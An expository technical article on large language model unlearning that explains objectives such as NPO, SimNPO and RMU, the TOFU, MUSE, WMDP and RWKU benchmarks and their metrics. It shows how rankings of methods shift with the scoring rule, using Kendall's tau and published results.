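# Why rankings of language model unlearning methods change with the test

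## Unlearning objectives, the tests used on them, and how to compare two rankings

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without some of its data. For a large language model, that data may be a private person's details, a copyrighted novel, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data would achieve this, but doing so for every deletion request is impractical. Researchers therefore briefly train the existing model further (fine-tuning) on an objective, a formula whose value improves as the model forgets.

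Suppose a developer trains a model to forget certain texts, and the model now fails on the questions used in that training. Papers differ on which objective also makes it fail on other questions about the same texts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found its loss, NPO, better than gradient ascent at all three sizes of forgetting task on its main benchmark. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ranks a simpler variant, SimNPO, above NPO. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method, which edits the model's internal activations, beats both on three benchmarks. These findings can all be correct, because each describes results on particular tests.

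### What counts as having forgotten

The forget set contains the texts or question-answer pairs whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should not change. A retain model is a model trained without the forget set, and Zhang and colleagues define the aim of unlearning as a model that behaves like it.

A retain model still answers questions about the material left out of its training. Its answers are fluent guesses, and some are right. An unlearned model therefore fails to match the retain model if it produces gibberish or gives the true answer a far lower probability than the retain model would. Both are cases of over-forgetting, as is the loss of related knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

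Most objectives fit one frame:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its answer. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the examples in a set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as the model does better on the data it should keep. The number $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the retain loss. The model assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ to $y$ given $x$, and the usual retain loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which ordinary training also minimizes.

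The objectives below differ mainly in $\ell_f$. The developer still has to choose $\lambda$, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. From here on, "method" means an objective together with these settings.

### The objectives

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Its forget loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GA}} = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

and minimizing it drives the probability of the forgotten answer down. The logarithm has no lower limit. Every tenfold fall in probability lowers the loss by the same 2.3 units, whether the fall is from 10% to 1% or from one in a billion to one in ten billion, so the training keeps pushing on answers that the model would never give anyway. Zhang and colleagues work this through for a simple linear classifier: on an example that the classifier has already forgotten, the gradient keeps a constant size, and the distance that the weights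 drift can grow in proportion to the number of steps. In their language model experiments the resemblance to a retain model improved for a short while and then fell away, general ability dropped to zero, and the output turned to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

GradDiff (gradient difference) keeps the same forget loss and adds the retain loss. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the two terms equal weight and draws one retain example for every forget example. The retain term penalizes the model for getting worse on the retain set, but the forget term still has no lower bound, so the result depends on whether the retain term can keep the forget term from changing the model too much.

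NPO (negative preference optimization) changes the forget loss itself. It descends from direct preference optimization, a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred answer and treat the forgotten one as dispreferred:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

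The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, the function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta>0$ is a setting. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the answer approaches zero, and it never falls below zero.

The gradient makes the effect easier to see. It equals the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}, \qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

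At the start $r=1$ and $w=1$, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, an example's weight drops to 0.18 once its answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. In a logistic regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's distance from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent. The weight falls more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta=0.1$, it is still 0.77 once the answer is a hundred times less likely, and in the limit of $\beta\to 0$ NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues use the name NPO for the forget loss alone and give the version with a retain term a separate label, whereas Fan and colleagues (2024) include the retain term in what they call NPO.

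SimNPO removes the reference model and corrects for length:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer and $\gamma\geq 0$ is a margin, normally zero. The argument for it starts from the weight just given. That weight depends only on how far a probability has fallen from its starting level, so an answer that the model knew by heart and one that it barely knew get the same treatment after the same relative fall. Fan and colleagues also found NPO weaker on short answers. On a score from 0 to 1 for resemblance to a retain model, it reached 0.58 on the half of the forget set with shorter answers and 0.81 on the half with longer ones.

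In SimNPO (with $\gamma=0$), the corresponding weight is $\frac{2p}{1+p}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$, with $p=\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}$. Since $p$ cannot exceed 1, the weight cannot exceed $1/|y|$, so long answers get less weight from the first step on. The loss is bounded below by zero, like NPO's, but it does not depend on the answer's initial probability.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on a different quantity. As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the forget loss of RMU as

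$$\ell_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \big\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\cdot \mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ denotes the activations at a chosen middle layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector, and $c>0$ is a scaling factor. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the activations and the scaled vector, which the formula squares. A retain term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. The forget loss doesn't use an answer $y$, so RMU can train on plain documents.

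Pushing the activations toward a random vector scrambles what the later layers receive whenever the forgotten subject comes up. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as flooding the model's internal channel with noise, and cites earlier work arguing that a random target can make the unlearned model incoherent. It also points out that the developer must draw the vector once and keep it fixed. A new vector at every step would push the activations in unrelated directions that cancel out, leaving the model little changed.

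Another approach trains the model to refuse the forget questions, by applying the ordinary prediction loss with "I don't know" in place of the true answer. Maini and colleagues used a hundred wordings of the refusal and added a retain term.

Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all lower the probability of particular answers to particular prompts, and any effect on other phrasings is a by-product. RMU disturbs the model's activations without targeting particular answers, so one might expect its effect to carry over to any question that produces similar activations. Kim and colleagues argue along these lines that methods acting on the output can change what a model says but leave the underlying knowledge recoverable. Their argument rests on how the methods work, and their results do not establish a general ranking, since RMU ranks above NPO for some combinations of model and forget set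 and below it for others.

### Four benchmarks

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes benchmarks that first teach the model something new by fine-tuning (TOFU and MUSE) from benchmarks that use a model as it comes (WMDP and RWKU). The large advantage of teaching the material first is that the experimenter knows exactly where the knowledge came from and can produce a retain model with little compute by fine-tuning again without the forget set. But fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also damage general abilities before unlearning starts, as Fan and colleagues (2025) mention.

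TOFU concerns 200 authors who do not exist. GPT-4 invented them and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, and the model learns all 4,000 by fine-tuning. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, that is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. For each question Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

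The numerator is the average probability of five wrong answers $\hat a$ to the question $q$, the denominator is the probability of a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$, and the exponents adjust for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the distribution of this ratio in the unlearned model with its distribution in the retain model. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the two models, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The other default number, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine results, from three metrics on each of three sets of questions (the remaining invented authors, real authors, and facts about the world). A single result near zero brings this mean close to zero.

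MUSE tests the removal of running text, either news articles or Harry Potter books, that the model was previously fine-tuned on. Its questions also come from GPT-4. The instructions printed in *MUSE* (2024) required each question to be answerable only from the supplied excerpt, with an answer no longer than a phrase and copied verbatim. Fan and colleagues (2024) report verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization on the forget and retain sets, and privacy leakage, which reflects how easily an outsider could detect that the model ever saw the forget set and should be close to zero. On the news articles, the original model scored 58.3 for verbatim memorization and 62.9 for knowledge, while a model retrained without the articles still scored 20.8 and 33.3. The tables mark lower scores as better on both measures, so a method that scores zero looks perfect on them, even though the standard is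 to match the retrained model.

WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that models learn in their original training, so there is no fine-tuning stage. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write multiple-choice questions with four options each. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) counts 1,273 questions in the biology part. The unlearning data consists of scientific papers and material from code repositories. It excludes the test questions because Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalize from limited samples to a whole field. The default measure is accuracy, with the highest-scoring letter from A to D taken as the model's answer. Nobody can retrain such a model without everything it has read about biology, so the unlearned model is compared with the 25% accuracy expected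 from random guessing instead of with a retain model. MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MT-Bench (conversation and following instructions) are used to check for damage to general abilities.

RWKU also tests the unlearning of knowledge that models already have, in this case about 200 famous people from Wikipedia. *RWKU* (2024) lists 13,131 questions on the material to forget. Of these, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank questions, 2,879 are ordinary questions, and 6,984, more than half, are adversarial questions designed to draw out the knowledge despite the unlearning. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring facts that the model should retain. The default score for both sets is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) reports that the benchmark also checks reasoning, truthfulness, factuality and fluency.

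### Four choices in every evaluation

An experiment that ranks unlearning methods involves a benchmark, a probe, a metric and a judge, even if the paper doesn't discuss them separately. The benchmark determines what the model should forget and how the model learned it. A question from TOFU helps illustrate the other three. It asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in, and the stored answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."

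A probe is a type of question, or a procedure, for testing whether the knowledge remains. The simplest is to repeat the stored question word for word. Others are to reword it, offer four genres to choose from, ask which author writes historical fiction, or make the genre one step in a longer chain of reasoning. Some probes are procedures, such as briefly retraining the model on part of the forget set to see how quickly the rest comes back.

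A metric turns the model's response into a number, and the choice of metric can matter more than it seems to. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the stored answer's words that reappear in the response in the same order. If the stored answer has ten words and ends in "historical fiction", a model that repeats the sentence but ends it with "Romance" scores 0.8, while a model that correctly replies "Historical fiction" scores 0.2. Much of the overlap comes from wording already in the question. Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE score of 0.36 for Llama-2-7B before it had learned anything about these authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. Other metrics ignore the written response and use the probability the model assigns to the stored answer, either alone or compared with the probability of wrong answers, as in the truth ratio. OpenUnlearning brings together 16 evaluations from three benchmarks.

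The judge decides whether a written answer reveals the forgotten knowledge. If the model replies that Montenegro sets her novels in past centuries, a word-overlap rule detects almost nothing, but a human reader would say that the answer reveals the knowledge. A second language model can replace the human reader. Multiple-choice questions need no judge, which is part of their appeal.

A statement such as "NPO forgets better than RMU" therefore applies to only one combination of the four. Papers that seem to contradict each other usually differ in more than one of the four, and sometimes in the method too. Dorna and colleagues note that RMU was at first available only for WMDP, and that the TOFU and MUSE implementations of NPO use different formulations.

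Generalization here means forgetting that extends to phrasings and formats absent from the unlearning data. Maini and colleagues warned early on that an algorithm might change the model's output only near the queries it trained on, giving a false impression of unlearning. The benchmarks differ in how well their default tests would detect this. TOFU tests the model on the same questions used in unlearning, and rewords only the answers in the truth ratio. WMDP trains on documents and tests on multiple-choice questions, so its test does involve a change of format, but always the same one. RWKU fixes no forget corpus, so how much the test differs from the training data depends on the text the developer chose to train on.

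A model that fails every question would pass any such test, so generalization counts as a success only if the model's answers on neighbouring material stay accurate. The boundary between the target and neighbouring material is partly a matter of judgement. When Li and colleagues tested an activation-based method on WMDP, the model kept most of its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, and they count that loss as unlearning too much.

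### Comparing two rankings

A ranking reversal occurs when method A scores better than method B under one test and worse under another. Kendall's tau summarizes how many such reversals separate two rankings of the same methods. It goes through the methods two at a time. A pair is concordant if both tests put the same method ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

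which gives 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The following figures are invented. They show the share of forget-set questions that a model still answers correctly after unlearning, so lower is better.

| Method | Direct questions | Reworded questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 24% | 40% |
| B | 8% | 20% | 33% |
| C | 15% | 31% | 27% |

Direct questions give the order A, B, C, and reworded ones give B, A, C. The pair A–B is discordant, while A–C and B–C are concordant, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 0.33$. Multiple choice gives C, B, A. All three pairs are discordant with the direct-question order, so $\tau = -1$. Only A–B is concordant with the reworded-question order, so $\tau = (1-2)/3 = -0.33$.

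Tau treats all pairs alike, so swapping the two best methods lowers it as much as swapping the two worst. In the table, the rankings from the direct and reworded questions agree fairly well but put different methods first. If B and C had changed places instead, $\tau$ would still have been 0.33, but A would have stayed first. When the question is which objective generalizes best, it helps to compare first place separately.

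With few methods, $\tau$ is also coarse. Three methods have six possible orders, and three of these give a $\tau$ of at least 0.33 against any fixed ranking, so a random order would reach that value half the time. Five methods make ten pairs, so each discordant pair lowers $\tau$ by 0.2, and a random order would agree completely only once in 120 times.

Finally, $\tau$ does not reflect the size of a difference between two methods or how reliably it recurs. In one comparison by Kim and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-8B has to forget 1% of TOFU, SimNPO has a forget quality of 0.84 and NPO 0.81, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.16 over three runs. SimNPO therefore ranks above NPO, but three more runs might well reverse the order. When the model has to forget 10%, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all score 0.00. Under the definition above, a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant but still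 counts in the denominator, so ties pull $\tau$ towards zero even when the two tests never rank a pair in opposite orders.

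## The same TOFU models under different scoring rules

The ranking of unlearning methods can change even when the benchmark, questions and models stay the same. Dorna and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on TOFU and then applied eight unlearning methods to the trained model. They scored each result for memorization, privacy and utility, and combined the scores using two formulas. SimNPO fell from first under one formula to sixth under the other, while GradDiff rose from last to first.

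Besides GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, the comparison includes four other methods. IdkNLL is ordinary training on "I don't know" answers. IdkDPO uses direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer such a refusal over the true answer. AltPO works the same way but replaces the refusal with a plausible false answer that the model itself generated. UNDIAL lowers the scores of the words to be forgotten in the original model's output and trains the model to imitate this altered output.

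### Three scores and a harmonic mean

Despite its name, the memorization score rises as the model forgets, because it combines four metrics that are each subtracted from 1. Extraction strength is the largest share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model can complete correctly when given the rest. If the model must be given the first eight tokens of a ten-token answer, extraction strength is 0.2. Exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before them. The other two metrics are the probability the model assigns to a reworded correct answer and a version of the truth ratio in which higher values mean more knowledge.

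The privacy score comes from membership inference attacks, which are used to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Dorna and colleagues used TOFU's own prompts to generate more invented authors, which gave them comparable examples that no model had been trained on. Each attack is measured by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random forget-set example as more familiar than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. The four attacks (LOSS, ZLib, Min-K and Min-K++) all use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a text. Each result is then converted into a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the unlearned model matches the retain model. A model that gives the forget set far *lower* probability than unseen text also scores badly, because an attacker can use that difference too.

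Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a fluency score from a classifier that detects gibberish in answers to the forget questions. It is scaled so that the original model scores 1.00.

At each stage Dorna and colleagues combine numbers with the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1}+\frac{1}{s_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{s_n}}$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the $n$ scores. A score close to zero has a huge reciprocal, which dominates the denominator whatever the other scores are. GradDiff scored 0.97 for memorization, 0.00327 for privacy and 0.79 for utility, so its two aggregates are

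$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.00327}+\frac{1}{0.79}} = \frac{3}{1.03+305.81+1.27} \approx 0.0097, \qquad \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.97}+\frac{1}{0.79}} \approx 0.87$$

The paper reports the first as 0.009. A plain average of the three scores would have been 0.59, putting GradDiff second, behind SimNPO at 0.65. The ranking therefore depends on the kind of average as well as the scores that go into it.

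### Two rankings of the same models

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Aggregate with privacy | Aggregate without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
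| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 (printed) |

Eight methods make 28 pairs. The two aggregates rank six of these pairs in the same order and 19 in the opposite order. The other three pairs are tied at 0.15 in the ranking with privacy. Kendall's tau is therefore $(6-19)/28 = -0.46$, which means the order is closer to reversed than to preserved. Some of the individual places mean little, because SimNPO leads RMU by only 0.01 and four methods lie between 0.14 and 0.15.

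Unlearned models are supposed to resemble the retain model, which gets only 0.31 for memorization because some of its guesses are right. A score well above 0.31 is therefore a sign of over-forgetting. The rule without the privacy score rewards over-forgetting, penalizing it only if utility also falls. Under that rule, four methods (GradDiff, AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO) beat the retain model's printed 0.58. The paper prints 0.58 for the retain model under both rules, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47, and six of the eight methods exceed that.

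The reversal may depend less on privacy than on the choice of target. Ignoring the privacy scores and ranking the methods by how close their memorization score is to 0.31 puts SimNPO first, followed by UNDIAL, RMU, NPO, IdkNLL, IdkDPO, AltPO and GradDiff. This order has a tau of 0.75 with the ranking that includes privacy. Much of the disagreement between the two published rankings thus comes from whether unlearning should minimize a model's knowledge or reduce it to the retain model's level.

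One practical argument for the rule without privacy is that the privacy score requires a retain model and a set of comparable unseen examples, and a developer who had the retain model would not need to unlearn anything. For this reason, Dorna and colleagues left privacy out when they tuned the methods. They allowed 27 trials per method (the printed grids contain between 20 and 27 settings) and kept the one with the best harmonic mean of memorization and utility, which is the aggregate without privacy. Both rankings therefore compare models selected under the rule without privacy, and a GradDiff model tuned with privacy included might have scored much better on privacy.

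The scores above come from the preprint. The version that Dorna and colleagues published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference covers 13 unlearning algorithms, up from nine, according to its abstract. In their conference slides, they still rank SimNPO first but add that the ranking is "highly variable" and depends heavily on how the methods are tuned.

### Testing the metrics themselves

If the choice of metrics decides which method ranks first, it helps to know which metrics to trust. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled, using the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU.

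Their faithfulness criterion measures how well a metric separates models that learned the forget set from models that did not, again as an AUC. They trained 30 models of each kind. Some of the models with the knowledge learned it from the original questions, others from reworded answers or from biographies. Some of the models that lacked it were trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of real celebrities, so a metric could not succeed just by detecting a familiar format.

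A metric is robust if its result still holds after the model is changed. One change is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision (here 4 bits) to save memory. Quantization adds no information about the forgotten authors, so a metric that detects more knowledge afterwards must have missed some before. The other change is relearning, which trains the model for one pass on the forget set. Some recovery is normal, since a retain model also learns from this data, but the metric gets a lower robustness score if the unlearned model recovers faster than the retain model does. Dorna and colleagues ran these tests on roughly 400 unlearned models, and left out those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric did not classify as unlearned before the change.

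Extraction strength ranked first overall, with 0.92 for faithfulness, 0.79 for robustness and a harmonic mean of 0.85. Exact memorization was second, with a harmonic mean of 0.80. The truth ratio had the highest faithfulness, 0.95, but its robustness of 0.59 lowered its harmonic mean to 0.73. The four membership inference metrics scored 0.81 to 0.93 for faithfulness but were not robust, and three of them took the last three places. This is a problem for the ranking that includes privacy, which depends heavily on these metrics.

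The faithfulness test doesn't justify dropping the privacy score and ranking by extraction strength, because none of its 60 models had gone through unlearning. They had either learned the facts or not, so the test shows whether a metric can distinguish these two groups, but not whether it can distinguish a model that never learned the facts from one that has over-forgotten them. A model that produces nothing resembling the answer gets the best possible extraction strength. The privacy score is the only one of the three that directly penalizes a model for forgetting more than the retain model.

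### Measuring what remains inside the model

All of these metrics are computed from a model's outputs or output probabilities. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a measure based on intermediate activations. Activation patching copies the activations at one layer of a model into the same layer of another model, which then completes the computation. For this measure, the receiving model is always the original one, trained on all of TOFU, because its later layers can still turn stored knowledge into an answer.

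They first copy in the retain model's activations and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Call this drop $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{ret}}$ for layer $l$. A large drop means that the original model holds knowledge at that layer that the retain model lacks. They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which gives $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{unl}}$. If the unlearned model no longer carries the knowledge, the second drop should be as large as the first. The depth score for one question is

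$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\mathrm{ret}}\cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\mathrm{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\mathrm{ret}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\mathrm{ret}}}$$

where the sums run over layers with $\Delta_l^{\mathrm{ret}}>0.05$ and "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. The score for a model is the average over questions, from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (erased to the level of the retain model).

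In one example from Lee and colleagues, an IdkDPO model is tested on a question whose answer is "historical fiction". At layer 13, the retain model's activations lower the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lower it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers is 0.21, so most of the knowledge is still available to the original model's later layers. To check the scale, they also scored models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set. The Llama-3.2-1B versions received 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00.

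The depth score can also vary greatly within one model. In an IdkNLL model, it was 0.62 for yes/no questions and below 0.05 for every other type, such as names and book titles. The suggested reason is that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a book title.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the test of metrics on 150 unlearned models, with one change to the robustness formula. Dorna and colleagues penalize a metric only when it detects more knowledge after quantization. If quantization lowers a ROUGE score from 0.4 to 0.2, the metric still gets a full robustness score, although the drop may only reflect worse writing. Lee and colleagues penalize changes in both directions. For relearning, they penalize recovery that is either slower or faster than the retain model's.

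| Metric | Overall score, one-sided robustness | Overall score, two-sided robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Min-K attack | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Depth score | not tested | 0.95 |

So the ranking of metrics also depends on a scoring rule. Among the 12 metrics that both groups tested, the truth ratio falls from joint third to ninth, and Min-K rises from tenth to fifth. The new formula may not explain all of these changes, since the pools of unlearned models also differ. Extraction strength ranks first among the 12 in both tests. The depth score beats it in the second test, but only the depth score's developers have run that comparison.

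When Lee and colleagues add the depth score, which measures the inside of the model, to the privacy score, the order of the methods changes very little. AltPO stays first, NPO and SimNPO swap second and third place, and the other five stay where they were. The two rankings have a tau of 0.93. NPO has the better result against membership inference (0.88 to 0.82), while SimNPO has the better depth score (0.74 to 0.62).

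The depth score alone gives a rather different order: UNDIAL (0.87), AltPO (0.82), SimNPO (0.74), IdkDPO (0.69), RMU (0.67), NPO (0.62), GradDiff (0.52) and IdkNLL (0.25). Its tau with the ranking that ignores depth is only 0.29. But UNDIAL's first place deserves little weight, because its overall score of 0.09 implies that its memorization or utility score was below 0.1. The model either still gave most of the answers it was meant to forget or had lost most of its general ability. Because the depth score is clipped, a model whose activations have moved far past the retain model's can also receive the same score as one that matches it exactly, a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

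Settings can affect the depth score more than the choice of objective does. When Lee and colleagues chose the best settings again with the depth score included, NPO's learning rate went from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and its depth score rose by 0.20, more than SimNPO's earlier lead of 0.12.

More surprisingly, Lee and colleagues' ranking barely resembles the earlier one. They also used TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B and the same eight methods, and their formula without the depth score has the same form as the one that put SimNPO first. Yet their order is AltPO, NPO, SimNPO, IdkDPO, GradDiff, RMU, UNDIAL, IdkNLL. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 13 are in the same order as in Dorna and colleagues' ranking with privacy, 12 are in the opposite order and three are tied, for a tau of 0.04.

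One reason is that Lee and colleagues included privacy when selecting each method's settings. GradDiff's privacy score is 0.79 in their table, compared with 0.003. The tradeoff is a lower harmonic mean of memorization and utility, which is 0.64 instead of 0.87 when calculated from the published scores.

Selection cannot explain SimNPO's result, though. The same calculation gives it 0.70 for memorization and utility in the newer study, compared with 0.49 in the older one. Dorna and colleagues selected settings by this number, so they would have kept any setting that reached 0.70. Both grids use the same learning rates, which suggests that the length of training or some other detail of the setup differed.

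The privacy scores may not be on the same scale either. Lee and colleagues report roughly zero for every IdkNLL setting they tried, while the IdkNLL model in the older study scores 0.17. For NPO, the two studies' combined scores for memorization and utility are nearly the same (0.70 and 0.69), but their privacy scores are 0.88 and 0.06.

### High Forget Quality and low privacy scores

A third comparison on TOFU seems to contradict the low privacy scores. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU to Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model of the same family, and evaluated the results with the OpenUnlearning software. On all three sizes of forget set, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on Forget Quality, out of a maximum of 1. In the ranking by Dorna and colleagues, NPO and AltPO scored 0.06 for resembling the retain model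 under attack.

| Forget set | Metric | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Forget Quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| 1% | PrivLeak | 29.43 | 4.28 | −5.41 | −29.93 |
| 5% | Forget Quality | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.988 | 0.466 |
| 5% | PrivLeak | 11.78 | −8.13 | −12.40 | −10.43 |
| 10% | Forget Quality | 0.942 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.581 |
| 10% | PrivLeak | 7.85 | −1.06 | −12.31 | 15.19 |

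MUSE measures privacy leakage with PrivLeak, the relative difference between a membership inference attack's AUC on the unlearned model and its AUC on the retain model. The ideal value is zero.

Forget Quality exaggerates some of the differences between these methods because it is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of the truth ratio. The 1% task has only 40 questions, so the gap must be a multiple of 1/40. The test's formula gives 0.9999 for a gap of 3/40, 0.919 for 5/40 and 0.766 for 6/40, which match the values in the table up to rounding. RMU appears to score far below NPO on this task, but their gaps differ by only one question. On the 10% task, which has 400 questions, the scores correspond to gaps of about 12, 13, 15 and 22 questions for AltPO, SimNPO, NPO and RMU. RMU does look worse there, but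 the order of the other three is weakly supported because their gaps differ by only about three questions at most.

The two metrics also rank the methods differently. The tau between the ranking by PrivLeak's distance from zero and the ranking by Forget Quality is 0.83 on the 1% task, −0.67 on the 5% task and 0.33 on the 10% task. These values are coarse because there are only four methods, but on the 5% task AltPO has the best Forget Quality and the worst PrivLeak.

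SPUL is an even clearer case. It is one of two methods in the study that don't change the model's weights. Instead, it learns input vectors that are placed before the question and steer the model away from the forgotten material. On the 10% task, SPUL has a Forget Quality of 0.001 and AltPO has 0.994, yet their PrivLeak values are almost equally far from zero, at 12.93 and −12.31.

Both metrics use the retain model as the standard, but they compare different quantities with it. Forget Quality uses the truth ratio, which doesn't change if unlearning lowers the probabilities of wrong and correct answers by the same factor. Membership inference uses the probability of the text itself, relative to texts the model has never seen.

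The same model can score 1 on Forget Quality and 0 on privacy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the retain model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.016, while the unlearned model gives them 0.000002 and 0.0000016. The ratio of wrong to correct is 0.8 for both models, and if this holds for every question, Forget Quality is 1. But the correct answer is ten thousand times less likely under the unlearned model. If answers about unseen authors still have a probability of around 0.02, an attacker can identify every forget-set example by its unusually low probability. The AUC is then 0 when it should be near 0.5, and the privacy score is also 0. NPO and AltPO both lower the probability of the stored answer, so they can produce this result if training goes too far.

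This explains how one model could have a high Forget Quality and a low privacy score, but it isn't enough to reconcile the two studies, because PrivLeak is also based on membership inference. Lee and colleagues adapted their privacy score from it. If the PrivLeak values are percentages, as their size suggests, NPO's 7.85 and AltPO's −12.31 on the 10% task correspond to privacy scores of about 0.92 and 0.88 on their scale. These are close to the 0.88 and 0.95 that Lee and colleagues found, and far from 0.06. The models that Gupta and colleagues evaluated were apparently closer to the retain model by both measures.

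Several differences between the studies could explain this. One uses a model with 3 billion parameters and the other a model with 1 billion. The privacy score in the older study is a harmonic mean over four attacks, so a single bad result can bring it close to zero, whereas PrivLeak in MUSE uses only Min-K. Dorna and colleagues also kept whichever setting scored best on forgetting and utility, which favours models that have forgotten more than the retain model. Gupta and colleagues list no learning rates or tuning procedure, so readers can't tell how aggressively they applied each method.

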